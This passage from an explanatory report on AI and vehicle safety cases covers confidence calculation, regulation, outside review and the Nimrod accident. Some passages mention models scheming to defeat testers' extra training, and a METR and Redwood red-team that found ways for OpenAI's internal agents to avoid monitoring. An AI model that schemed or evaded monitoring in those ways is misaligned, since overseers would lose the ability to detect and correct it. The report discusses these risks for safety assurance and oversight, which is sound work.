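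The difficulty is choosing the numbers. Bloomfield and Rushby admit that the probabilities in their worked example were "plucked from the air", and consider the relationships between the facts more important than the exact values. Changing one number at a time can show which doubt matters most. They also warn against generating a network automatically from the diagram of a safety argument, because the diagram doesn't show how claims depend on one another and somebody has to work that out.

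### Dempster-Shafer belief functions

With ordinary probability, an assessor who is 60% sure that a claim is true must be 40% sure that it is false. Dempster-Shafer theory lets the assessor leave some of that 40% undecided. An assessor might assign 60% to "safe", 10% to "unsafe" and 30% to "can't tell". The belief that the system is safe is then 60%, and its plausibility, which is everything not assigned to "unsafe", is 90%. The gap between the two represents what the assessor doesn't know.

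If a second, independent expert gives the same figures, Dempster's rule multiplies the two sets together. 12% of the total pairs one expert's "safe" with the other's "unsafe", so the rule discards that part and scales up the rest to total 100%. Belief rises to 82% and plausibility to 92%.

A rule that discards contradictions can give absurd results. If one investigator is 99% sure that bad data caused a crash, another is 99% sure that a software bug did, and each gives the remaining 1% to a broken sensor, the rule assigns 100% confidence to the sensor because it is the only cause both consider possible, even though each thinks it very unlikely. Researchers have proposed many alternative rules, which Bloomfield and Rushby take as a sign that nobody has settled the matter.

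A related method, subjective logic, assigns each claim levels of belief, disbelief and uncertainty that add up to 100%. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) proposes a way to calculate all three throughout an argument, from the evidence up to the main claim.

### Assurance 2.0

Bloomfield and Rushby's own approach puts logic before numbers. In *Assurance 2.0* (2020), the evidence must be strong enough to cross a threshold, every step of reasoning should be deductive (if the premises are true, the conclusion must be), and the developer must search thoroughly for defeaters. The aim is an "indefeasible" case, in which no credible new information would change the decision.

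Barrett and colleagues illustrate the approach with a hypothetical promise by a developer. Nobody can test a model for kinds of cyberattack that nobody has thought of, so the developer claims that it can detect a new kind of attack and take the model offline within seven days. Three smaller claims support this:

- Monitoring detects every new kind of attack within one day.
- Staff update the safety case within five days of detection.
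- They take the model offline within one day of finding that it is no longer acceptably safe.

The steps' durations of one, five and one add up to seven, but the conclusion follows only if each step starts as soon as the previous one ends. A weekend between two of the steps would make that false. Assurance 2.0 requires the developer to state this condition as a "side-claim", which a reviewer can challenge.

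The evidence for the last step is a successful shutdown drill. Evidence that managers under commercial pressure don't follow such procedures would be a defeater. Until the developer deals with it, the claim and everything above it in the argument count as unsupported. The developer can refute the defeater, change the system or the argument, or accept the remaining doubt after showing that the risk it carries is negligible.

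Reviewers also have to ask how much the evidence changed their minds. One measure is the ratio of how likely the evidence is if the claim is true to how likely it is if the claim is false. If a good monitor passes a certain test 98% of the time and a bad one 70%, the ratio is only 1.4. A reviewer who was 90% sure that the monitor was good would be 92.6% sure after it passed, so almost all of that high confidence was there before the test.

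Bloomfield and Rushby calculate a probability only after an argument has passed these checks. They used to multiply the confidence in each claim or add up the doubts, as in the ten-claim example. They no longer recommend either method for general use, because both give very low confidence in any large argument. In their new method, the calculation depends on why a step has several claims. The table shows the results of five calculations for claims held with 90%, 85% and 80% confidence.

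| How the claims relate | Calculation | Confidence in the conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| All are needed, and their doubts may overlap in any way | 1 minus the sum of the doubts | at least 55% |
| All are needed and are independent | Multiply the confidences | 61% |
| Each builds on the one before | 90% × 89% × 95%, where the later figures assume that the earlier claims hold | 76% |
| Each covers an equal, separate part of the risk | Average the confidences | 85% |
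| Each independently removes doubts about the same conclusion | 1 minus the product of the doubts | 99.7% |

The choice of calculation can therefore reduce the doubt from 45% to 0.3%. A developer who wants a high figure has an incentive to describe the claims as independent support for the same conclusion. Bloomfield and Rushby guard against this with another side-claim, that the sources of support are different enough. If testing and code analysis separately give 95% and 90% confidence that a program is sound, together they give 99.5%. But a reviewer who is only 90% sure that the two methods are different enough should accept just under 90%. This side-claim would be hard to defend for two AI components, since Bloomfield and Rushby consider the inner workings of machine-learned systems too opaque to give the understanding that justified confidence requires.

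### Testing the confidence methods

The most thorough criticism of these calculations comes from NASA. In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (2016; journal version 2017), Graydon and Holloway examined twelve methods. They reproduced the inventors' own examples where they could, then changed a few inputs to see whether the answers still made sense. They found counterexamples to nine methods. Of the other three, two had no example they could reproduce, and the third's example was unsuitable for this test.

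Several methods for scoring confidence in a safety argument can let strong evidence mask weak evidence. One method gave a score of 0.80 to the main safety claim of an argument in which the developer had dealt with 21 hazards. Graydon and Holloway then replaced the evidence for one hazard with evidence that was almost worthless, and the score fell only to 0.77. When they relabelled 19 of the well-supported hazards as a single hazard, without changing the system or the evidence, the score fell to 0.08. The score depended more on how the engineers had divided up the hazards than on their failure to control one of them.

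Another method produced high confidence in a system's safety even when an assessor had almost no confidence that the list of hazards was complete. Cutting confidence in the list's completeness from 85% to 0.1% reduced confidence in safety only from 89% to 86%.

A third method assessed how often a system fails separately from how severe its failures are, so it gave the same results for a system whose most common failures were trivial and one whose most common failures were catastrophic. A fourth scored a hazard log on whether the checker was independent and whether there were records of staff competence. Two incompetent engineers who checked each other's work could get the top score, even if the records showed that they were incompetent.

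These counterexamples show that a plausible answer in one example is poor evidence that a method works. They don't show that probability theory is wrong, and Graydon and Holloway don't claim otherwise. The best empirical support the two found was an experiment with 31 master's students and a survey of 21 safety experts. They wanted researchers to check whether different assessors get similar answers, whether harmless changes to an argument leave the result the same, and whether systems with higher scores have fewer accidents.

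Bloomfield and Rushby reply that their method avoids the counterexamples because they check the logic before calculating anything, and would reject an argument whose hazard list was almost certainly incomplete. In less extreme cases, their formula gives sensible changes. If confidence in the list rises from 85% to 99.9%, confidence in safety rises from 76.5% to 89.9%. This answers the particular examples well, but it doesn't meet the demand for experiments, since a reviewer could still be wrong about the logic or the inputs.

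Practitioners seem to share the doubts. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 of them, in which 13 viewed quantitative methods negatively and one viewed them positively. The work involved is another obstacle. Diemert and Weber (2026), in *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases*, modelled how many decisions assessors have to make as an argument grows. A method called Certus needed the most decisions in the worst case but took less effort on average than Bayesian networks or Dempster-Shafer theory.

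### Trying it on a frontier safety case

Barrett and colleagues tested whether Assurance 2.0 could produce a useful confidence figure for a frontier model. They took the published template for arguing that a model lacks dangerous hacking abilities, expanded the part about new kinds of attack, and assessed the seven-day shutdown promise. This part of the argument requires seven probabilities: one for each of the three smaller claims given its evidence, one for the side-claim attached to each, and one for the side-claim that no time passes between steps.

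The researchers chose illustrative values between 60% and 90%. Multiplying them gives:

(0.6 × 0.8) × (0.9 × 0.9) × (0.8 × 0.7) × 0.8 ≈ 0.17

The doubts add up to 150%, so the guaranteed minimum confidence is zero. To reach 95% by either method, the developer would need about 99.3% confidence in every element. This argument is only a small part of the full safety case.

The 99.3% requirement does not depend on the invented inputs, although the low result does. It is hard to see how anyone could be that sure a company will switch off a profitable product within a day. Bloomfield and Rushby later re-examined the example and concluded that multiplying is correct here because each step depends on the one before it. So their improved method does not fix the argument.

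Barrett and colleagues tried using a panel of language models to estimate such probabilities. They ran 50 copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, gave them roles such as economist or policy analyst, and asked for forecasts in up to five rounds, showing each copy the others' answers between rounds. On 100 questions with known answers from the forecasting site Metaculus, the panel was better calibrated than the site's human forecasters, meaning its probabilities more closely matched how often the predicted events happened.

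The panel then estimated how likely eight objections to the hacking argument were to hold up. It gave seven of them probabilities between 62% and 73%, including 67% for the objection that developers have incentives not to shut a model down. It gave 19% to the eighth, that models might scheme to defeat the testers' extra training. Ten repeated runs gave similar figures.

The panel's consistency doesn't show that its answers were accurate. All 50 panellists were the same model, so they could share the same mistakes, and as Graydon and Holloway point out, a method that always answered "medium" would be perfectly repeatable. A forecaster can also be well calibrated without much insight. If 40% of a set of events happen, a forecaster who says 40% every time is perfectly calibrated but can't tell which events are more likely. The panel did tend to avoid extreme probabilities. Questions about a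 company's future conduct may also be quite unlike those on a forecasting site.

Barrett and colleagues suggest dealing first with defeaters that threaten the logic of the argument or would force a large redesign. They rank the rest by adding the probability that a defeater holds to the confidence the developer would gain by refuting it, then dividing by the effort required. With equal weights, their example gives 1.38 for the defeater about detecting attacks and 0.85 for the one about shutdown. But adding the two quantities is questionable. A defeater with a 90% chance of being right and no effect on the conclusion would score 1.8 at moderate effort (0.5) and rank above both. Multiplying the quantities would give it a score of zero.

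Their overall advice is to go through the process without trusting the final number. The figures can help a developer compare two versions of an argument or decide where to look for more evidence. Barrett and colleagues also recommend:

- Developers should bring in outside "safety-case red-teamers" whose job is to find defeaters.
- Somebody should write common guidelines for assessing confidence in frontier safety cases, which did not exist at the time.
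- Executives should see the quality of the evidence, the quality of the argument and the degree of expert agreement alongside any probability.

They also suggest that the main claim could include a probability, such as "the chance of losses above $1 billion is no more than 1%". The developer would then have to argue for that limit explicitly. This seems better than attaching a percentage to "no unacceptable risk", because people can be 95% confident in that claim while disagreeing about what it means.

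### Language models as authors and critics

Writing and challenging a large argument takes a lot of expert time, so researchers have tried giving some of the work to language models. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) describes earlier projects in which GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o drafted safety arguments from patterns written as formal rules, or looked for defeaters in existing arguments. It finds that nobody had used a language model to automate the review of these arguments, and proposes doing so.

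Language models are better suited to finding objections than to drafting a safety case, because a false objection usually just wastes some time, while a false claim may end up in the case. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) calls automated searches for objections promising but says they have limited coverage and still rely on human judgement. *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026) looks at how to sort good objections from bad ones without a person reading them all.

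A search for defeaters, or reasons an argument might fail, should be judged on both the share of its objections that are real and the share of the real weaknesses it finds. If an argument has 20 real weaknesses and a model raises 50 objections, 15 of which each identify a different one, those shares are 30% and 75%. A developer could answer all 50 objections and appear thorough while five weaknesses remained. Researchers can measure both shares by planting known mistakes in an argument, although a model that finds planted mistakes may be worse at finding natural ones.

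*Defeater Cards* (2026) warns about "confidence-inflating" defeaters, which are superficial objections that make a case look well tested. It proposes recording the reason for raising each defeater, its possible impact and the reason for any dismissal. This matters more once a model can produce hundreds of weak objections in a few minutes. If one copy of a model writes the argument and another criticises it, both may overlook the same thing, which is the same problem as with the 50-member panel.

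### Why confidence decays

Even a sound argument describes a system at a particular time. Suppose the ten earlier claims are all true on the day of release, but each has a 0.5% chance per month of becoming false. If the changes are unrelated, the chance that all ten are still true after a year is 0.995¹²⁰, or about 55%. The chance falls this far even if nobody made a mistake in the original argument or found new evidence against it.

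Changes that affect an AI system can be hard to see. Lee and colleagues point out that a company whose product relies on another firm's language model may not control when that model is updated, or even know about the updates. After a model's release, people also discover new abilities in it, users bring it new tasks, and attackers share better tools.

A dynamic safety case links claims to measurements that the developer keeps taking, often called safety performance indicators. If an indicator crosses a set limit, staff must review the claim and everything that depends on it. For a chatbot built on a supplier's model, the links might look like this:

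| Claim | Indicator | Trigger for review |
|---|---|---|
| The model is the one the testers examined | Supplier's version number, and answers to a fixed set of prompts | Any unexplained change |
| People use it mainly for the tasks tested | Share of conversations about other tasks | Above 5% |
| The safeguards slow attackers down | Hours a red team needs to get past them | Half the original figure |
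| Staff can switch it off within a day | Time taken in surprise drills | Any drill that takes longer |

Some methods recalculate confidence as measurements arrive. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) does this by expressing confidence as belief, disbelief and uncertainty. Under a common rule in subjective logic, eight successful shutdown drills would give 80% belief that the next will succeed and 20% uncertainty. Two failures would then change the figures to 67% belief, 17% disbelief and 17% uncertainty. But reliable shutdown is important enough that a developer should investigate after the first failure rather than wait for belief to fall below a threshold.

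The limits need to be set carefully because ordinary variation can cross them. If a chatbot averages four reported incidents a week and eight trigger a review, chance alone will cause two or three reviews a year. If the true rate doubles, there is a 55% chance of noticing in the first week. That is a reasonable compromise for one indicator, but a safety case with ten like it would produce a false alarm about every two weeks, and staff might stop taking the alarms seriously.

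A review must also finish before the harm is done. Under the seven-day shutdown promise, the developer spends five of the days revising the safety case while the model stays available. In a fast attack, the developer would have to restrict the model before revising the safety case. Each indicator measures a claim that has already been written down, so the developer also needs people to investigate incidents that don't match any indicator.

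## Who requires a safety case, and who checks it?

The strongest legal duty to write a safety case for an AI system comes from two UN rules on automated driving. The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, where governments agree common rules for vehicles, voted for both on 24 June 2026. They cover any system that can do all the driving within its operational design domain, including one that needs a person ready to take over. Japan's representative described the rules as relying more on the safety case, the manufacturer's safety management and monitoring on the road than on tests with pass marks, according to a session report in *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) from GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation.

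### Two rules with different legal force

UN Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 agreement whose members include the EU, Japan and South Korea. Under that agreement, an authority must approve a vehicle type before anyone can sell it, and members recognise one another's approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 falls under a 1998 agreement that also covers the US, Canada and China. *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith, 2026) explains that each country in the 1998 agreement decides whether and how to turn the text into national law.

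News reports often treat the two as one, which has confused the dates. Regulation 185 will count as adopted and enter into force around 30 January 2027, six months after the United Nations (2026) notified governments on 30 July, unless more than a fifth of the members object. A member can still opt out of applying it. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* gives roughly one month for "the regulation" to enter into force, which cannot be right for Regulation 185.

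NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that the Global Technical Regulation needed only the June vote to be formally established. The regulation binds no manufacturer until a country writes it into law, so as of early December 2026, neither text by itself obliges anyone to produce a safety case. In the meantime, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets out the EU's own procedure for approving fully automated vehicles.

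China has said that its national rules build on the global draft and add more detail. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the American law firm Sidley, says the US "almost certainly" won't copy the text into its regulations. NHTSA is instead updating its voluntary guidance, possibly with a chapter on safety cases, and is taking comments until July 2027.

### What the manufacturer has to argue

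The main claim is that the system poses no unreasonable risk and drives at least as safely as a "competent and careful human driver". According to Sidley, the safety case must show how the manufacturer set its safety objectives, found and reduced the hazards, and validated the system for its intended use. The manufacturer must describe that use in detail, including the places, road types, speed limits, weather, lighting and traffic. The evidence comes from simulation, test tracks and real roads, and the manufacturer must show that its simulation tools are credible and that it understands their limits.

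Like ISO/PAS 8800, the UN rules set no numerical pass marks, so much depends on how the competent and careful driver is defined. Suppose a car travelling at 20 metres per second can brake at 5 metres per second squared. A driver who reacts in 0.75 seconds stops in 55 metres, and one who takes 1.5 seconds needs 70. If an automated car hits an obstacle that appeared 60 metres ahead, the quicker driver would have stopped in time, but the slower one would also have hit it. The manufacturer could therefore pass or fail depending on which driver it chose for the comparison.

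Carmakers and consumer advocates both object to this vagueness. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents most carmakers selling in the US, told NHTSA that nobody can currently quantify the comparison with a human. It also objected to a flat requirement that the system's driving "shall not cause collisions", since sensors get blocked and other people behave unpredictably. Consumer Reports (2026), which tests products for American consumers, said the comparison is insufficient without objective criteria for judging it.

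The manufacturer must also run a safety management system, which sets out the responsibilities and procedures for handling safety from development until after the cars are on the road. These duties extend to its suppliers. Internal and external auditors check the system periodically. They might look at whether staff investigate near misses, or whether a safety manager can hold back a release. But a company with excellent procedures can still build a bad detector, so each driving feature needs a safety case as well.

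According to GlobalAutoRegs, the Netherlands proposed in October 2026 that manufacturers run a similar management system for AI, covering data, training, testing and changes to models. One aim is to avoid reapproving every model update. That would save much work, but an audit of the procedures would not show whether a retrained model drives as safely as the old one.

Once the cars are on sale, the manufacturer must report critical events promptly, follow up within 30 days where required, and submit safety data every year. Sandhu and colleagues list collisions, emergency manoeuvres, cybersecurity incidents and driving outside the operational design domain among the reportable events. Most of these would not appear in a crash count. For example, Waymo's cars entered a closed freeway section without hitting anything. A rule like this could make that reportable if Waymo had excluded closed roads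 from the cars' operational design domain.

Reporting thresholds are hard to set. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation complains that a "medical attention" threshold could cover someone buying a bandage at a pharmacy, and that a towing threshold could cover a minor bump that damages an automated car's sensor. Consumer Reports wants each report to include more context, such as whether a remote worker was assisting the car. It also wants companies to report miles driven, since twenty collisions over ten million miles is a far better record than twenty over ten thousand.

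Regulators also want warning signs that appear before anyone is hurt. The European Commission tested some on data from 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 at telling crashes from normal driving, where guessing would score 0.5. This measure is useful for comparing fleets, but most individual alarms would probably be false because normal driving is so much more common than crashing.

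### Who judges the argument

Under Regulation 185, the approval authority reviews the management system, evaluates the safety case and can run its own tests. Draft guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs lets assessors base those tests on claims in the safety case, including tests at or beyond the edge of the operational design domain. For example, if a manufacturer claims that its car recognises thick fog and stops safely, the assessor can test that claim. If the driving system is involved in a collision during the approval tests, the manufacturer must find the root cause. If the driving system contributed to the collision, the manufacturer must also show, before approval, that it has fixed the problem.

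Governments have not adopted this guidance yet. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) lists a possible vote in March 2027, about two months after Regulation 185 could enter into force. In September, a British paper found that some requirements in the regulation have no matching assessment provisions, and vice versa. An authority could therefore have no agreed way to check whether a manufacturer has met a requirement.

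Japan has raised a deeper problem with end-to-end systems, in which a single AI model handles both perception and driving decisions. An assessor of the stop-sign detector could trace an error from the camera to the brakes through separate components, each with its own requirement. An end-to-end model lacks these separate components, so its manufacturer may struggle to find the root cause of an error. Japan wants governments to identify the issues with these systems before considering specific requirements for them.

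One authority's approval can also be accepted in many other countries. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) reports that Switzerland asked whether the requirements on an authority's competence apply to countries that accept another's approval. Britain's representative answered that they apply only to the authority granting it. A second full review would defeat the purpose of mutual recognition, but without one, a manufacturer could take its safety case to the authority it expected to be least demanding and then sell the car in every country that accepts the approval.

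In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA mostly investigates after the vehicles are on the road. Consumer Reports warns that safety cases added to this system could become "unreviewed self-attestations", and wants either NHTSA or independent experts to assess them. The Alliance replies that rules about a company's internal processes depend on subjective judgement, even with outside reviewers. It also doubts that outside testers have the technical capacity to cover complex real-world situations.

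The Alliance is right that judgement remains, as it does in any safety case, but the manufacturer's staff have to exercise the same judgement, and they have a product to sell. If reviewers lack the skill, governments can train them or hire better ones. *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), from the FIA, the international federation of motoring clubs, seems fair in calling the rules a beginning rather than "the definitive validation of this technology".

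### What frontier developers owe

No frontier developer needs a government to approve its safety case before releasing a model. The closest equivalent to Regulation 185 is the safety and security chapter of the EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Signing the code is voluntary, but it is a way to show compliance with the EU AI Act's binding duties for general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk".

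A company that signs the code must send the EU's AI Office a report on each such model. The report must argue that the model's risks are acceptable, state the safety margins, and describe the foreseeable conditions under which the argument would no longer hold. The code also calls for independent outside evaluation, with exceptions, such as when a company has looked for a qualified evaluator and not found one.

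American states mainly require disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes large developers publish a framework describing how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. They must also publish a summary of the risk assessments with each new frontier model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. The law prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It doesn't require the developer to argue that the assessments, taken together, show the model is safe enough.

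New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois has passed a similar law, SB 315. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), it also requires large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028, the first such requirement in any state.

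The value of an audit depends on the standard the auditor checks the company against. Suppose a company commits in its framework to testing each model for hacking abilities before release. An auditor can confirm that staff ran the tests without judging whether the tests were too easy. Someone reviewing a safety case would have to judge that, because the claim that the model is safe depends on it.

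Developers can address several laws in one document. The *Frontier Governance Framework* that OpenAI (2026) published on 28 May covers both the "catastrophic" risks of California's law and the "systemic" risks of the EU's. Its processes apply to released models, but only "in some cases" to models used internally, for risks that arise from getting around oversight. Internal use deserves at least as much attention, because a company may use its most capable model in its own research for months before anyone outside can use it.

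The White House is relying on voluntary commitments. Reuters reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. The deadline implements an accord that companies signed with President Trump on 29 September. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, by 31 January 2027, so the companies will have to choose auditors before those standards are settled.

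| Rule | Does it require an argument that the system is safe? | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 185 | Yes, before sale | Approval authority |
| Global Technical Regulation 26 | Yes, where a country adopts it | Depends on national law |
| EU code of practice | Yes, for companies that sign | EU AI Office, and usually outside evaluators |
| California's SB 53 | No, disclosure | State authorities can enforce it |
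| New York's RAISE Act | No, disclosure | State authorities can enforce it |
| Illinois's SB 315 | No, disclosure and an audit | Independent auditor from 2028 |
| White House accord | Not in the steps announced for December and January | Auditors whom the companies hire |

### Dissent and vetoes inside a company

For most frontier models, employees of the company that wrote the safety case review it first. To keep this review from becoming a formality, OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines for safety cases in training call for a team member other than the author to write a dissent report. Each senior reviewer can veto the training run, and a finding that invalidates the safety case triggers a pause.

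The dissent report gives someone the job of looking for defeaters. A colleague on the same team knows which tests the team rushed and which results surprised people, which an outsider might need weeks to find out. People also find it easier to criticise a project when that is their assignment. However, the dissenter still has the same employer as the author and may share the assumptions behind the author's mistakes. The reviewers should see the full report, because a summary by the author could leave out the strongest objection.

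Giving each reviewer a veto makes a review much more likely to catch a fatal flaw than deciding by majority vote. Suppose five reviewers examine a safety case with a fatal flaw, and each independently has a 40% chance of noticing it. At least one will notice it 92% of the time, and a majority will do so only 32% of the time. But if each reviewer would also wrongly reject a sound case 10% of the time, vetoes would block 41% of sound cases, compared with about 1% under a majority vote.

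That drawback seems acceptable when the danger is irreversible and the team can revise its case and try again. But the 92% figure holds only if the reviewers' mistakes are unrelated. If all five read the same summary and miss the same things, the chance of catching the flaw falls to 40%, the same as with one reviewer. Reviewers may also hesitate to use a veto that would delay an expensive training run. A company could show that the veto is real by recording how often reviewers use it and what happens afterwards.

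The pause needs a similar safeguard. Somebody has to decide whether a finding invalidates the safety case, and after months of work the team will be tempted to call it a minor exception. This is another reason for the case to list in advance the results that would invalidate it.

### Outside reviewers with a desk in the building

Anthropic has given outsiders the most access. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), it announced that six staff from METR, the nonprofit evaluator, had access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. The comparison is only partly right, because bank examiners work for a regulator with legal powers, while METR has access because Anthropic agreed to it.

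Under this arrangement, METR concluded in November that Anthropic's August risk report had understated how much AI was accelerating the company's research. In a separate assessment published on 5 November, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research.

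Five days later, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met the threshold in its safety policy for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current ones.

The public version of METR's assessment gives its conclusion, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers speed up. This may be a good reason, because publishing ways to speed up AI research could increase the risk that METR was measuring. But the public then has to trust METR's judgement without being able to check it. One remedy would be to give the full version to a second reviewer, such as a regulator, who could say publicly whether the evidence supports the conclusion.

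METR has also tested a safeguard at OpenAI directly. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026) describes how one researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent three weeks with deep access to the system that monitors OpenAI's internal AI agents. They found several ways for an agent to avoid monitoring, and found that OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs at all when the test began.

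A safety case claiming at that point that monitors covered OpenAI's training runs would have been false, but a reviewer who had only the document could easily have believed it. OpenAI now monitors every reinforcement learning run, along with evaluations of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. Of the reviews described here, this one had the clearest effect on a safeguard, and it depended on access to the system itself.

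In mid-November, OpenAI announced agreements with four "embedded assessors": METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) says each assessor works within an agreed scope. The assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Four organisations can check a safety case better than one if they examine different things and use different methods. But each could do its part well without anyone checking whether their findings together show that the system is safe, which is the purpose of a safety case. At least one assessor should review the whole argument, including how the others' findings connect.

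Independence is also a matter of degree. Apollo worked with OpenAI on the training method that reduced scheming, so it would be an awkward choice to judge a safety case that relies on that method. METR reviews both OpenAI and Anthropic, which gives it a useful basis for comparison, but it depends on both companies for access. An assessor that expects to lose access after a harsh report has a reason to soften its findings, even if nobody threatens it. A law that guaranteed access would reduce that pressure more than any promise from a company.

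If an evaluator must choose, access is probably worth more than an unrestricted right to publish, because an evaluator can't report a problem it had no chance to find. The right to publish matters most when the company disagrees with the finding. None of these assessors can keep a product off the market as an approval authority can, so publication is their main way of influencing a company that won't listen. A delay can greatly weaken that influence. If a report on a model's safeguards appears three months late, the company may already have replaced the model, and people will have used the old one without knowing what the assessors found.

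## Do safety cases make systems safer, or only justify decisions?

On 2 September 2006, an RAF Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft, XV230, caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, killing all 14 people on board. The Nimrod had a safety case, completed the year before, in which engineers had rated the hazard that destroyed the aircraft as "tolerable".

The British government asked the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave to investigate, and Parliament received *The Nimrod Review* (2009) three years later. Haddon-Cave concluded that fuel had most likely overflowed during refuelling, run back along the outside of the fuselage and seeped into a compartment that contained a very hot air pipe. The safety case made several false statements about this compartment and the parts in it, which the Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases (MASSC)* now uses as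 a warning to others:

| What the safety case stated | What was true |
|---|---|
| A system in the compartment would detect and put out a fire | The compartment had no such system |
| The hot pipe was in use only while the engines started | Crews routinely used it throughout the flight, for extra air conditioning |
| Insulation kept the surface of the pipe cooler | The insulation had gaps, was in poor condition in places and did not cover every section |
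| A fuel coupling would leak once in a million flying hours | Couplings leaked about 30 times a year in 1988 |

A mechanic with a torch could have corrected the first and third statements, and any crew member could have corrected the second. At the rate given in the fourth, a fleet that flew 10,000 hours a year would average one leak a century. Even if that rate applied to each coupling, and every aircraft had 100 of them, the fleet would average only one leak a year.

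The safety case also missed the most likely source of the fuel, a valve just in front of the compartment. Earlier flights had shown that the valve could release fuel during refuelling, and that fuel on the outside of the aircraft could re-enter it further along.

### How the Nimrod's safety case went wrong

BAE Systems, the manufacturer, wrote most of the safety case. BAE left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified", including the fire hazard from the hot pipe. According to Haddon-Cave's summary of the review, BAE deliberately did not tell its customer how many hazards it had left unresolved. The Ministry of Defence's project team then dealt with the outstanding hazards itself and rated the fire hazard tolerable. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, signed off BAE's work without reading any of BAE's reports.

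Haddon-Cave called the Nimrod safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" and concluded that a competent one would have prevented the accident. The underlying problem was that everyone involved assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so they thought they were documenting something they already knew.

Thirty years of flying is weaker evidence than it looks. If a fleet has flown 300,000 hours without a fire of this kind, the rate could still be as high as one in 100,000 hours by the 3/n rule. The Nimrod had also changed. BAE's predecessor fitted permanent air-to-air refuelling equipment in about 1989, and the RAF began using the aircraft much more heavily in the late 1990s. If only 30,000 of the hours came after changes like these, the rate could be as high as one in 10,000 hours.

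*Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) describes a wider culture of "paper safety" in the armed forces. Consultants charged large fees for long documents, though they might never have seen the aircraft. Few people at the Nimrod's home base knew that its safety case existed, and the complete version was available at only one computer terminal, on a BAE site. Auditors tended to focus more on whether the authors had followed the procedure than on whether the safety case was right.

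Lord Cullen had already heard similar criticisms in his inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash of 1999. One came from a former railway inspector, who said that auditors seldom asked whether a safety case was adequate. Because inquiries into two different industries found similar faults, it is hard to dismiss the Nimrod as one badly run project.

Haddon-Cave still wanted to keep safety cases, and in 2017 called them "invaluable" when people use them properly. His review recommended that the armed forces write them in-house, keep them short, give maintainers and operators a major role, and rename them "risk cases" so that nobody would start by assuming the system was safe.

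### Leveson's objection

Nancy Leveson, who developed the hazard analysis method STPA, thinks the problem goes deeper than bad management. *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (Leveson, 2011) defines a safety case narrowly, as an argument for why a system is safe. In *Cost-Effective Safety Certification of Software-Intensive Systems*, Leveson argues that someone can always make such an argument, whether or not the system is safe. Because of confirmation bias, people who set out to prove a system safe will focus on evidence that it is, and interpret doubtful evidence the same way. Leveson concludes that regulators should not certify a system based on an argument for its safety, and that engineers should instead try to show how it could be unsafe.

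A bias toward favorable evidence can mislead a reviewer even if nobody lies. Suppose a developer runs 40 tests on a monitor that watches an AI agent. A good monitor would pass about 38 of them and a bad one about 28. If the developer's report describes only 20 tests that the monitor passed, the reviewer can't tell whether the monitor is good or bad, because either kind could have passed those 20. The reviewer needs to see the failures, which the developer has the least reason to look for.

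Leveson's argument is strong, but it proves less about the Nimrod than Leveson suggests. The *Cost-Effective Safety Certification* slides say that the Nimrod review placed primary responsibility for the accident on the use of safety cases, but the review also blamed named individuals, design flaws from three different decades, and years of budget cuts and reorganisation. The safety case failed to catch a fire hazard that already existed, and it may have made things worse by giving people false confidence.

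The answer also depends on how a safety case is defined. A safety case that follows the Ministry of Defence's current rules on counter-evidence is more than an argument that a system is safe. Leveson's objection then becomes a question of whether people who want a system approved will look hard for reasons to reject it.

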